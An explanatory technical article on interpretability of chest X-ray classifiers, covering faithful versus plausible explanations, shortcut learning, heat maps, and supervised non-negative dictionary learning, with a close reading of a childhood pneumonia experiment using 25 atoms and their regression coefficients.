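# Dictionary atoms, regression weights and heat maps as explanations of chest X-ray classifiers

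## Chest X-ray classifiers and what counts as a faithful explanation

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes in a chest radiograph and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each abnormality on a fixed list. Most are deep neural networks, which compute the number from millions of learned weights that nobody can interpret individually. Developers therefore often supply an explanation with the number. Some add a heat map, which marks the image regions credited with the prediction. Others build the classifier from a few learned component images, called atoms, and give each atom a regression weight that anyone can look up. Both are meant to show a doctor or engineer what the number depends on, but an explanation can look sensible and still fail to do so.

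In a chest X-ray, bone and heart muscle absorb much of the beam and appear pale, while air absorbs little, so healthy lungs appear dark. Pneumonia fills the air spaces with fluid, which shows as a pale haze. Hospitals routinely use chest X-rays for diseases such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, but reading them takes specialised training and readers may miss lesions, as the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* notes. The images also show objects that are not part of the anatomy, such as drains, pacemaker wires and the metal letters radiographers use to mark left and right.

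### From image to probability

A classifier receives the radiograph as a grid of grey values. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121, a widely used network that slides small learned filters across the image. It turns a 320 by 320 pixel radiograph into a 10 by 10 grid with 1,024 feature values in each cell, then averages each feature over the grid. A final layer uses the 1,024 averages to compute a score for each of 14 findings.

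That final layer is logistic regression, a method much older than deep learning. It multiplies each input $x_j$ by a coefficient $w_j$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $b=-1$, inputs of 2 and 1, and coefficients of 1.2 and −0.4, the sum is $z = -1 + 2.4 - 0.4 = 1$ and the probability is about 0.73. Raising the first input by one while holding the second fixed multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, whatever the starting values. To get a yes-or-no answer, the user picks a threshold and labels every case above it positive.

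Researchers usually grade classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A difference in the share of sick patients between hospitals does not by itself change AUROC. But AUROC does not measure how well a classifier works at a particular threshold, the score above which it reports the finding. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their DenseNet from its training hospital to Stanford, it still ranked cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC above 0.82, but at the old threshold the share of edema cases it caught fell from 42% to under 1%.

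### The datasets and their labels

Five public collections recur in this research, and they differ in who supplied the labels. The smallest holds X-rays of children aged one to five from a medical centre in Guangzhou, China. Two expert physicians graded the diagnoses and a third checked the evaluation set, according to Hugging Face's *chest xray pneumonia*. UCF's *Chest X-Ray Images Pneumonia* lists 5,863 images in two classes, normal and pneumonia, but its three parts (5,216 for training, 624 for testing and 16 for validation) add up to 5,856.

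ChestX-ray14, from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health, contains 112,120 frontal radiographs of 30,805 patients. Software extracted its labels for 14 findings from the written radiology reports, as it had for the earlier *ChestX-ray8* (2017). *CheXpert* (2019) introduced Stanford's collection of 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients. Its 14 training labels also came from software run on reports, but three radiologists labelled 200 studies for evaluation, and a consensus of five provided the labels for another 500. MIMIC-CXR comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a version with 377,110 images and labels from two language tools run on the reports. *VinDr-CXR* (2020) contains 18,000 scans from two Hanoi hospitals, which radiologists labelled directly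 from the images, marking where the important findings lay.

The source of the labels can change which model looks best. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 Cambridge X-rays without seeing the reports, and label the reports without seeing the X-rays. The models' scores and ranking changed with the set of labels used, and for some diseases the best model under one set did badly under the other. A report draws on the patient's history, which someone labeling only the image doesn't see. Image readers also sometimes disagree with each other. In *CheXthought* (2026), which covers 22,712 X-rays read more than once, agreement was 0.92 for pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung) but only 0.44 for the vaguer label "lung opacity", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

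### How well current models do

Deep networks now do about as well as radiologists on new images from the hospital that supplied the training data, but they often do worse on images from elsewhere. The two networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained on ChestX-ray14 reached average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.837 on that dataset. The DenseNet's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with CheXpert, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with VinDr-CXR, probably because the radiologists' labels in Hanoi are cleaner. The trial protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* reports a similar spread across findings for the system chosen for the trial, with external validation figures from 0.81 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 0.96 for pneumothorax.

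How well a classifier compares with human readers depends heavily on the readers and the system. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites one study in which software working alone detected 64.4% of chest abnormalities, compared with 49.2% for emergency physicians and 83.9% for an expert radiologist. In another study it cites, an algorithm detected 95.0% of critical findings and radiologists detected 84.4%. Cipriano (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* that AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays found 209 undiagnosed lung malignancies.

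### Faithful and plausible

A classifier can score well by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset without being evidence of the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on test images from the same source as the training images but fail on images from elsewhere. An ordinary test set cannot expose them because it contains the same cues. One of the paper's examples is a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

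An explanation ought to catch this sort of problem. Whether it can depends on the difference between plausibility and faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew for language software and which applies just as well to images. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

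An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an invented case shows. Two hospitals pool their X-rays. At one, a referral centre, most patients have pneumonia and radiographers place a metal letter beside the shoulder. The other uses no letter. A network trained on the pooled X-rays gives a high pneumonia score whenever the letter is present, but the explanation software colours whichever part of the lung is haziest. For a referral-centre patient who does have pneumonia, the network gives a score of 0.92 and the software colours a cloudy lower lobe red. A radiologist finds this explanation plausible. However, the score stays at 0.92 when an engineer blots out the lobe and drops to 0.15 when she blots out the letter, so the explanation is unfaithful. A red patch over the letter would have looked absurd, but the hospital could have learned from it that the network was relying on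 the letter.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when someone will act on it, and they draw two rules for testing faithfulness. First, people should not judge it by eye, since someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Second, explanations should not be scored against correct answers supplied by people, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well. They also reject treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will deviate from the model somewhere, and it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough to rely on for a given model and kind of image.

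### Readable models and added explanations

To explain a classifier, a developer can either restrict the model to a form that people can read, or train whatever works best and add an explanation afterwards (called a "post hoc" explanation).

The best-known case for readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that a separate explanation that matched the black box perfectly would itself be the model, making the black box unnecessary. Every separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Even an explanation that agreed on every output could be wrong about which factors the model used. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model may predict re-arrest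 from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions well even though the model never used race.

That argument applies to explanations that are themselves small predictive models. Heat maps don't predict anything, and Rudin criticizes them instead for being incomplete, because they show which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses that part. She prints two heat maps for the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

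Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables; in her own work on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. For images, she grants that deep learning has brought major gains and claims only that some forms of readability can be built into a model without losing accuracy. Any loss of accuracy from using a readable model for chest X-rays should therefore be measured in each case. Rudin also argues that an explanation that is partly wrong can't be trusted, which is stricter than necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation is an approximation, but conclude that researchers should find out where the approximation holds.

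Lipton (2016) raised the objection to Rudin that is hardest to answer, two years before her paper appeared. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three things people might mean when they call a linear model, such as logistic regression, readable. The first is that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails that test, and a compact neural network may come closer to passing it. The second is that every part has an intuitive meaning. This requires the inputs to have one too, so a weight on an obscure, heavily engineered input explains very little. The third is that the training procedure is well understood, and here linear models do have the advantage. Lipton adds that even the weight on a clear input can change with the other inputs in the model. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk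 may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or infancy.

The DenseNet described above illustrates his point. Its last step is an ordinary logistic regression whose coefficients can all be inspected, yet nobody calls the network readable, because the regression's 1,024 inputs have no evident meaning. A later formal result favours linear models but doesn't address this difficulty. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another if certain questions about its decisions take less computation to answer, and proves, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. But a question can take little computation to answer even when the answer is a list of inputs that mean nothing to a radiologist.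 The readability of a classifier built on atoms therefore depends on whether a person can say what each atom shows.

Lipton also criticises added explanations, which he warns can end up optimised to be "misleading but plausible". Jacovi and Goldberg hold inherently readable models and added explanations to the same standard. They write that inherent readability is a claim until someone has verified it, and cite attention weights in language models, which researchers considered self-explanatory until tests cast doubt on them.

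### Ways of testing an explanation

Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy, and different proxies can give different results, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. At minimum, it must be possible for an explanation to fail the test, since a test that no explanation could fail supports none of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this requirement as a demand for independence.

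One severe test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot have reflected what the network learned. Stability tests slightly change the image, or train the same kind of model again, and check whether the explanation changes even though the predictions don't. These tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones, since software that shaded the lungs in every image would be perfectly stable.

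Location tests compare the marked region with one that a radiologist outlined. They are popular and easy to run, and the red patch in the invented case would pass one. But by Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the outline shows where a person thinks the evidence is.

Interventions, like the engineer's blotting out of the letter, address the question more directly. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly downloadable systems, five of which answer written questions about an X-ray. They kept each question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray, or blacked out the area a radiologist had marked. One medical model answered yes to every question whatever the image. Four systems did use the image, yet left about half of their correct answers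 unchanged when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. A language model that received no image scored 55.3%, ahead of two systems that did. None of this was visible in the accuracy figures. However, a black rectangle makes an X-ray unlike anything in the training data, and the score may change for that reason alone. The team partly controlled for this by also blacking out an area of equal size elsewhere in the picture.

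Because there is no known right answer to compare an explanation with, experimenters can create one by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial cue, such as a letter in one corner, to the diseased cases in the training set, confirm that the trained model depends on it, and then check whether the explanation marks the cue.

Error detection and reader studies test whether explanations are useful. In error detection, researchers check whether explanations of wrong predictions differ from explanations of right ones. A faithful heat map can fail this test, because a false alarm can arise from something in the lung just as a correct diagnosis does. In reader studies, researchers give clinicians explanations and measure their decisions, but better decisions don't prove that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful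 words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would quickly learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

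## How atoms are learned, with and without diagnosis labels

A program can learn atoms from the images alone, or from the images together with their diagnosis labels.

The usual method for images alone is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It starts from a large table $X$ with one column per image and one row per pixel, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

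Each column of $W$ is an atom with one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. $W$ as a whole is the dictionary. Each column of $H$ is the code of one image, which lists how much of each atom goes into rebuilding it. The user picks the number of atoms, $r$, and the program searches for the $W$ and $H$ with the smallest squared reconstruction error. This error is the squared difference between the true and rebuilt brightness of each pixel, summed over all pixels and images. According to *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015), the method only works on data without negative entries. Pixel brightness meets this condition.

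### Why adding without subtracting tends to give parts

Take three images of four pixels each, where the first two pixels are the top half of the picture and the last two are the bottom half. With two atoms, the factorisation is easy to find by hand:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\2&0&1\\0&3&3\\0&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first image is bright only at the top. Atoms can't cancel each other, so any atom used in this image must be dark at the bottom. Likewise, any atom used in the second image must be dark at the top. With only two atoms, one has to be the top patch and the other the bottom patch. The third image is then one unit of the top patch plus three of the bottom patch. This solution is unique, except that the atoms can be reordered or rescaled, for example by doubling an atom and halving the amount used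 in each image.

If negative numbers were allowed, the atoms $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$ would rebuild the same images just as exactly. The first image would be the sum of the two. Its lower half would be dark because a bright patch and a negative patch cancel, and neither atom would be a part of any image. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and very common method, allows this cancelling.

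In the best-known demonstration on real pictures, Lee and Seung (1999) applied NMF to photographs of faces. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) compares the NMF atoms with those from PCA. The two methods rebuilt the faces about equally well, but some of the NMF atoms were recognisable as eyes, noses or a mouth.

NMF doesn't always find parts, however. Suppose the collection holds only the images $(2,2,1,1)$ and $(1,1,2,2)$, so that both patches are always at least partly bright. The top and bottom patches still rebuild the images with zero error, but so do two atoms that are copies of the images, so minimizing the error doesn't favor the patches. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, notes that on some datasets NMF gives atoms that cover the whole picture instead of parts, and adds explicit constraints to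 make the results sparser. NMF could give either kind of atom on chest X-rays, since every one shows ribs, a heart and two lungs in roughly the same places.

### Adding the labels

NMF learns atoms without diagnosis labels, choosing those that most reduce reconstruction error. A faint haze at the base of one lung accounts for far less brightness than the outline of the chest, so representing the haze reduces the error less. Supervised dictionary learning also uses the labels, and chooses atoms that both rebuild the images and predict the diagnosis.

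The version that matters most here comes from Lee, Lyu and Yao (2022), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning with Auxiliary Covariates*. For two classes, such as pneumonia ($y=1$) and normal ($y=0$), the program minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,a_i)\;+\;\xi\,\lVert X-WH\rVert_F^2, \qquad \ell(y,a)=\log(1+e^{a})-y\,a$$

Here $a_i$ is the classifier's score for image $i$ before the logistic function turns it into a probability, and the program learns the regression coefficients $\beta$ used to compute that score at the same time as $W$ and $H$. The first term is the usual loss for logistic regression. For each image, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The second term is the reconstruction error from NMF, multiplied by a number $\xi$ (xi) that the user sets. The score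 can also include ordinary variables such as smoking status or body mass index, each of which has its own coefficient and enters the score directly rather than through the atoms.

The weight $\xi$ on the reconstruction error determines which dictionary the method selects. Suppose dictionary A has a classification loss of 10 and a reconstruction error of 100, while dictionary B has a loss of 40 and an error of 60. With $\xi=1$ the totals are 110 and 100, so the method selects B, which reconstructs the images better. With $\xi=0.1$ the totals are 20 and 46, so it selects A, which classifies better. A very large $\xi$ reduces the method to plain NMF. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the atoms no longer have to resemble anything in the images. The same $\xi$ can give strong supervision on one dataset and weak supervision on another, because the reconstruction error grows with the number of pixels and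 the scale of their brightness.

The idea goes back to *Supervised Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2008), whose objective also added a classification loss to a reconstruction error. It allowed negative entries and included a penalty that pushes most of each code to zero, so each image uses only a few atoms. The method was tested on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Learning the atoms for reconstruction alone and fitting a classifier afterwards gave an error rate of 4.33%. Learning both together reduced it to 3.56%, and a version that also trained the model to make the wrong classes fit badly reached 1.05%.

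Two other experiments by Mairal and colleagues bear on whether people can interpret atoms. In one, they discarded the learned coefficients, kept the atoms, computed new codes by reconstruction alone and trained a fresh classifier on those codes. Atoms learned with labels still did much better than atoms learned without, so the labels had changed the atoms themselves. In the other, they classified small patches of two textures. With 30,000 training patches, the error rate was 19.0% for atoms learned for reconstruction and 14.3% for atoms learned with labels. Yet they describe the two dictionaries as "visually quite similar", so a person comparing them would have had little idea which one separated the textures better, or why.

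Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, later extended the approach to a wider range of tasks, including regression.

### Two ways to compute the score

Lee and colleagues sort supervised dictionary models into two families by how they compute the score:

$$a_i=\beta^{T}h_i \quad\text{(feature-based)}, \qquad\qquad a_i=\beta^{T}W^{T}x_i \quad\text{(filter-based)}$$

A feature-based model, such as the 2008 one, multiplies each atom's coefficient by the amount of that atom in the image's code. A filter-based model multiplies each atom by the image pixel by pixel, adds up the products and multiplies the total by the coefficient, without using the code for prediction. Filter-based models became common about ten years later, in supervised versions of NMF.

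Feature-based and filter-based models can give quite different values for the same atom. For example, one atom might cover only the top half of the four-pixel picture, $(1,1,0,0)$, and another all of it, $(1,1,1,1)$. The evenly bright image $(1,1,1,1)$ then has the code $(0,1)$, because the second atom alone rebuilds it. The top-half atom therefore adds nothing to the score in a feature-based model. In a filter-based model it has a value of 2, because it overlaps two bright pixels. Lee, Lyu and Yao (2023), in *Exponentially Convergent Algorithms for Supervised Matrix Factorization*, note that the two values coincide if the atoms rebuild the image perfectly and are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and the product of any two is zero. Atoms without negative entries can be orthonormal only if no two share a bright pixel.

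Filter-based models are also closer to neural networks. Since $\beta^{T}W^{T}x=(W\beta)^{T}x$, the score is a logistic regression on the raw pixels, where each pixel's weight is its brightness in each atom times that atom's coefficient, summed over the atoms. The score is also the output of a small two-layer network with $W$ as the first layer and no nonlinearity between the layers. Only the reconstruction term and the ban on negative entries push the first layer towards pictures that a person might recognise.

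### The missing label

When a feature-based model is trained, the program computes the code $h_i$ that reduces both terms of the objective, the first of which contains the label. The code therefore depends on both the image and its diagnosis label. A new patient's X-ray has no label, so the program can't compute its code in the same way.

The solution, which goes back to the 2008 paper, is to try every label in turn:

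$$\min_{y}\;\min_{h}\;\; \ell(y,\beta^{T}h)+\xi\,\lVert x-Wh\rVert^2$$

For a pneumonia classifier, the program first sets the label to pneumonia, finds the best code given that label and records the total loss. It then does the same with the label set to normal, and predicts the label with the lower loss.

An example with one pixel and one atom shows how much the assumed label can change the code. Let the pixel and the atom both have brightness 1, and let $\beta=2$ and $\xi=1$. If we assume pneumonia, the best code is 1.10 and the loss is 0.12. If we assume a normal image, the best code is 0.34 and the loss is 1.53. The program predicts pneumonia because that loss is lower, but a code of exactly 1 would describe the picture best.

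A quicker method, which Lee and colleagues call a heuristic, fits the new image's code by reconstruction alone and ignores the label term. The coefficients are then applied to a different kind of code from the one they were fitted to. The training codes were fitted using their labels, so they will usually separate the classes more cleanly than the codes of new patients do. If the label term is kept for new images, the amount of an atom reported to a doctor may partly reflect the diagnosis the program was trying out.

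Filter-based models avoid the problem, because they need only the image and the atoms to compute a score. Their codes serve reconstruction alone.

### Training one table at a time

The objective is hard to minimise because it is not convex. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest value. The objective lacks this shape because it multiplies unknowns together. Suppose one atom with brightness $w$, used in amount $h$, must rebuild a pixel of brightness 1. The error is zero at $w=2,\ h=0.5$ and at $w=0.5,\ h=2$, but halfway between them, at $w=h=1.25$, the squared error is 0.32. If either number is held fixed, the error is a bowl in the other. Similarly, the full objective is convex in each of $W$, $H$ and $\beta$ while the other two stay fixed.

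Block coordinate descent takes advantage of this. In the version that Lee and colleagues used in 2022, the program works as follows:

1. Fill $W$, $H$ and $\beta$ with starting values, with no negative entries in $W$ or $H$.
2. Hold $H$ and $\beta$ fixed and improve $W$. Compute the direction in which the objective falls fastest, take a step that way, and reset any entry that has become negative to zero.
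3. Hold $W$ and $H$ fixed and improve $\beta$. This is ordinary logistic regression. If there are extra variables such as smoking status, improve their coefficients in the same way.
4. Hold $W$ and $\beta$ fixed and improve $H$, again resetting negative entries to zero.
5. Return to step 2, and gradually reduce how far each table may move in a round.

The program also limits the overall size of each table. In a filter-based model, the labels act directly on the atoms in step 2. In a feature-based model, they act on the codes in step 4, and the atoms change only afterwards, when the program adjusts them to rebuild the images from the altered codes.

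Step 5 uses a shrinking limit because plain alternation among three or more tables can cycle without converging, as a 1973 counterexample shows. Lee and colleagues prove that, with the limit, the program approaches the set of stationary points from any start. At a stationary point, no small permitted change would improve the objective to first order. Getting within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of one takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}(\log \varepsilon^{-1})^2$ rounds.

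A stationary point may not be the best solution, and there may be more than one best solution. The two sets of atoms for $(2,2,1,1)$ and $(1,1,2,2)$ had equal errors, and *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) is about this non-uniqueness in NMF. Two runs with different starting values can therefore produce different atoms, and so different coefficients to explain.

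The team's 2023 paper has a much stronger guarantee, but for a different kind of dictionary. The filter-based objective depends on the tables only through the products $W\beta$ and $WH$. Lee and colleagues put these products side by side in one large matrix and treat the objective as a function of that matrix, which makes it convex. The program takes a downhill step, replaces the result with the nearest matrix that $r$ atoms could produce, and repeats. Under certain conditions, the distance from the global optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. If that factor is one half, 20 rounds reduce the distance about a millionfold. The main condition is that the objective's largest curvature be less than three times its smallest. Feature-based models have a similar result, but they need an additional penalty on large values, and a heavy penalty can move the solution away from that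 of the original problem.

This method can't keep $W$ and $H$ non-negative. *Supervised Matrix Factorization* (Lee, Lyu and Yao, 2024) explains that it recovers the atoms from the large matrix by singular value decomposition, which gives no way to find the best non-negative atoms. The global guarantee therefore applies to atoms that can cancel each other, which makes them harder to read. It also covers only the products, since many different pairs of $W$ and $H$ give the same $WH$. The 2024 paper returns to non-negative tables and block coordinate descent, with step sizes that adapt during training, and again proves convergence to a stationary point. It also calculates how large a penalty on large values must be to make the objective bowl-shaped near a solution.

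### A test with a known answer

With real X-rays, nobody knows which atoms are the right ones. Lee and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the best atoms for rebuilding the images differ from the best atoms for predicting the labels, and both are known. They made 500 images by adding together the same ten handwritten 2s and ten 5s from MNIST in random amounts, plus some noise. An image was more likely to get the label 1 the more it overlapped with ten 4s and the less it overlapped with ten 7s, none of which were used to make the images. Each model that used atoms was limited to two, so it had to compromise between shapes like 2 and 5, which rebuild the images well, and shapes like 4 and 7, which predict the labels well.

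The team trained on 80% of the images, tested on the remaining 100, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the results for the non-negative models, with reconstruction error expressed as a multiple of NMF's.

| Model | $\xi$ | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, then regression | – | 55.2% | 1.0 |
| Regression on all 784 pixels | – | 72.0% | no reconstruction |
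| Filter-based | 10 | 74.4% | 7.4 |
| Filter-based | 1 | 75.6% | 3.2 |
| Filter-based | 0.1 | 78.8% | 3.3 |
| Filter-based | 0.01 | 82.2% | 3.3 |
| Feature-based | 10 | 73.2% | 3.3 |
| Feature-based | 1 | 74.6% | 3.3 |
| Feature-based | 0.1 | 73.6% | 3.3 |
| Feature-based | 0.01 | 64.6% | 3.3 |

NMF followed by regression failed completely. The reported sensitivities and specificities imply that 60 of the 100 test images had the label 1, so labeling every image 1 would have scored 60%. The filter-based model became more accurate as supervision increased, and at $\xi=0.01$, with only two atoms, it was ten points more accurate than a regression on all 784 pixels. The feature-based model did worst when supervision was strongest, possibly because its training codes had come to depend on labels that the test images lacked. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

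On 100 test images, an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so most of the gaps between the supervised models and the pixel regression could be due to chance. The filter-based model also had an advantage, because the team generated the labels by overlaying digits on the images, which is how that model computes its score. Reconstruction hardly changed as $\xi$ rose, though it should have improved, and at $\xi=10$ it became much worse, perhaps because training had not converged after 200 rounds.

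The paper's main text also gives different numbers from its full table of results. In the text, the filter-based model at $\xi=10$ has an accuracy above 80%, "more than double" that of NMF with regression, which is impossible if NMF with regression scored 55%. The text also gives about 91% for the filter-based version without the non-negativity constraint at $\xi=0.1$, where the table has 71.2%. The text and the table evidently describe different runs, but in both, NMF with regression came last and the filter-based model beat the pixel regression.

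Even here, plain NMF did not separate the parts. It learned two nearly identical atoms that both looked like a typical blend of 2 and 5. The filter-based model's atoms changed with $\xi$, and the model was most accurate when they were hardest to recognise. With $\xi=1$, they looked like a 5 and a 2. At 0.1 and 0.01 those shapes faded. One atom became an abstract pattern with a large coefficient, and the other looked something like an 8, apparently a 2 and a 5 on top of each other.

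The recognisable atoms could also mislead people. At $\xi=1$ the atom shaped like a 2 had a negative coefficient. This describes the model accurately, since its score falls when an image overlaps more with that atom. But someone looking at the atom would naturally conclude that the label had something to do with 2s, when it depended on 4s and 7s. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 2 had a negative coefficient because it partly overlaps with a 7.

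The trade-off is clearer in the team's experiment on 17,880 job advertisements, 866 of them fraudulent. The models used word frequencies in place of pixels, so each atom was a group of words. NMF's groups described ordinary lines of work such as healthcare, because 95% of the advertisements were genuine. The team graded the models by F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged advertisements that were fake. NMF with regression scored 0.16, regression on all the words scored 0.44, and the filter-based model scored 0.46 at $\xi=0.1$. Raising $\xi$ to 10 lowered its score to 0.28 but reduced its reconstruction error from 1.15 to 1.08 times NMF's.

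In this case the atoms stayed readable under supervision. At $\xi=1$, the group with the largest positive coefficient contained "money", "earn" and "link". But words keep their meaning however the program groups them, whereas people can interpret a pattern of pixels only if it looks like something they recognize. When the team moved on to children's chest X-rays, the more accurate of its two models again had the less readable atoms.

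## The childhood pneumonia experiment: 25 atoms and their coefficients

Lee and colleagues tested their method on the Guangzhou X-rays of children aged one to five. They wanted to show that atoms and a regression could give promising results and be much simpler and easier to train than a deep network. They shrank each X-ray to 180 by 180 pixels, represented it as a column of 32,400 brightness values, and labelled pneumonia 1 and normal 0.

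The paper's image counts are inconsistent, as UCF's are. Lee and colleagues report 5,863 images in total, but their 4,273 pneumonia and 1,583 healthy cases add up to 5,856. Their 5,216 training and 624 test images add up to 5,840 because they leave out the 16 validation images. These gaps are too small to have changed the results much.

The mix of classes matters more. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* reports a test set of 390 pneumonia images and 234 normal ones, so a program that always answered "pneumonia" would get 62.5% right. Pneumonia makes up a larger share of the original training set, at 3,883 of 5,232 images, or 74%. A model fitted to that share will lean towards predicting pneumonia on the test images. No child seems to have images in both sets. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*, which used a version of the collection with a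 test set of the same size, reports that all of a child's images fall in the same part. If so, test accuracy is not inflated by images of children who were also in the training set.

### Settings and accuracy

Lee and colleagues learned 25 atoms by plain NMF and another 25 with the feature-based supervised model, in which each coefficient multiplies the amount of an atom in the image's code. For the supervised model, they set $\xi$, the weight on reconstruction error, to 50. They also added an L1 penalty of five times the sum of all the amounts in the codes, which makes the program rebuild each image from fewer atoms.

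They chose these settings after trying all 24 combinations of six $\xi$ values and four penalty sizes. The paper doesn't mention validation images or say which images they used to compare the combinations. If they used the test images, the best score is partly due to luck.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "pneumonia" | 62.5% |
| Logistic regression on 32,400 pixels | 82% |
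| Filter-based model, 20 atoms, $\xi=0.01$ | 84.3% |
| Deep network of Kermany and colleagues (2018) | 92.8% |

The feature-based model, whose atoms Lee and colleagues interpret, was less accurate than the filter-based one.

The filter-based model classified about 14 more of the 624 test images correctly than the pixel regression did. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this lead could be due to chance. The gap to the deep network is much larger. The filter-based model made 98 mistakes (84.3% accuracy), and the deep network made about 45 (92.8%). Lee and colleagues also report an F-score of 87.9% for the filter-based model. Together with its accuracy, this implies that the model missed about 34 of the 390 pneumonia cases and wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in about 64 of the 234 healthy children, more than a quarter.

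Training and testing the feature-based model took under two minutes on a laptop, and the filter-based model took about ten. The versions with a global guarantee needed about an hour, and the paper omits their results.

### Three atoms that stand out

Lee and colleagues call the regression coefficients for the NMF atoms "quite neutral". In the supervised dictionary, three of the 25 atoms had coefficients about ten times as large as the rest. Using more of two of these atoms raises the pneumonia score (coefficients 0.052 and 0.046), while using more of the third lowers it (−0.066).

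Lee and colleagues described the atom with the negative coefficient as having almost no signal "around the lung", meaning that it is dark there. The two atoms with positive coefficients have the opposite contrast, bright around the lung and weak elsewhere. Since healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray and pneumonia makes them paler, they found that the atoms fit the basic appearance of normal and pneumonia images. They also warned readers to "pay extra caution when interpreting machine learning results as a clinical statement".

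These atoms don't explain the team's most accurate model, which was filter-based and had different atoms. Lee and colleagues found those atoms "too noisy" and less interpretable. The filter-based model's $\xi$, the weight on rebuilding the images, was 0.01, while the model with the readable atoms used a weight 5,000 times as large.

The medical reading of the three atoms is plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on what makes the amount of each atom go up or down. Because entries can't be negative, the amount of a dark-lung atom can stay the same when the lungs get brighter. Suppose we divide the picture into two regions, the lungs and everything else. One atom is bright only over the lungs, $(1,0)$, and the other, the dark-lung atom, is bright only outside them, $(0,1)$. A healthy child has a brightness of 0.3 in the lungs and 0.6 elsewhere, so the code is $(0.3,\,0.6)$. If pneumonia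 raises the lungs to 0.4, the code becomes $(0.4,\,0.6)$, with the same amount of the dark-lung atom as before.

That atom can't detect dark lungs, because it is blank there. It measures how bright the rest of the picture is. If the real atom is dark over the lungs, then the atom with the largest coefficient in the model gets its value mainly from pixels outside them. A change in the lungs can still affect it indirectly, by altering the amounts of the other 24 atoms. So the arithmetic doesn't quite check whether the lungs are clear, though anyone who looked at the atom and its coefficient would naturally say that it does.

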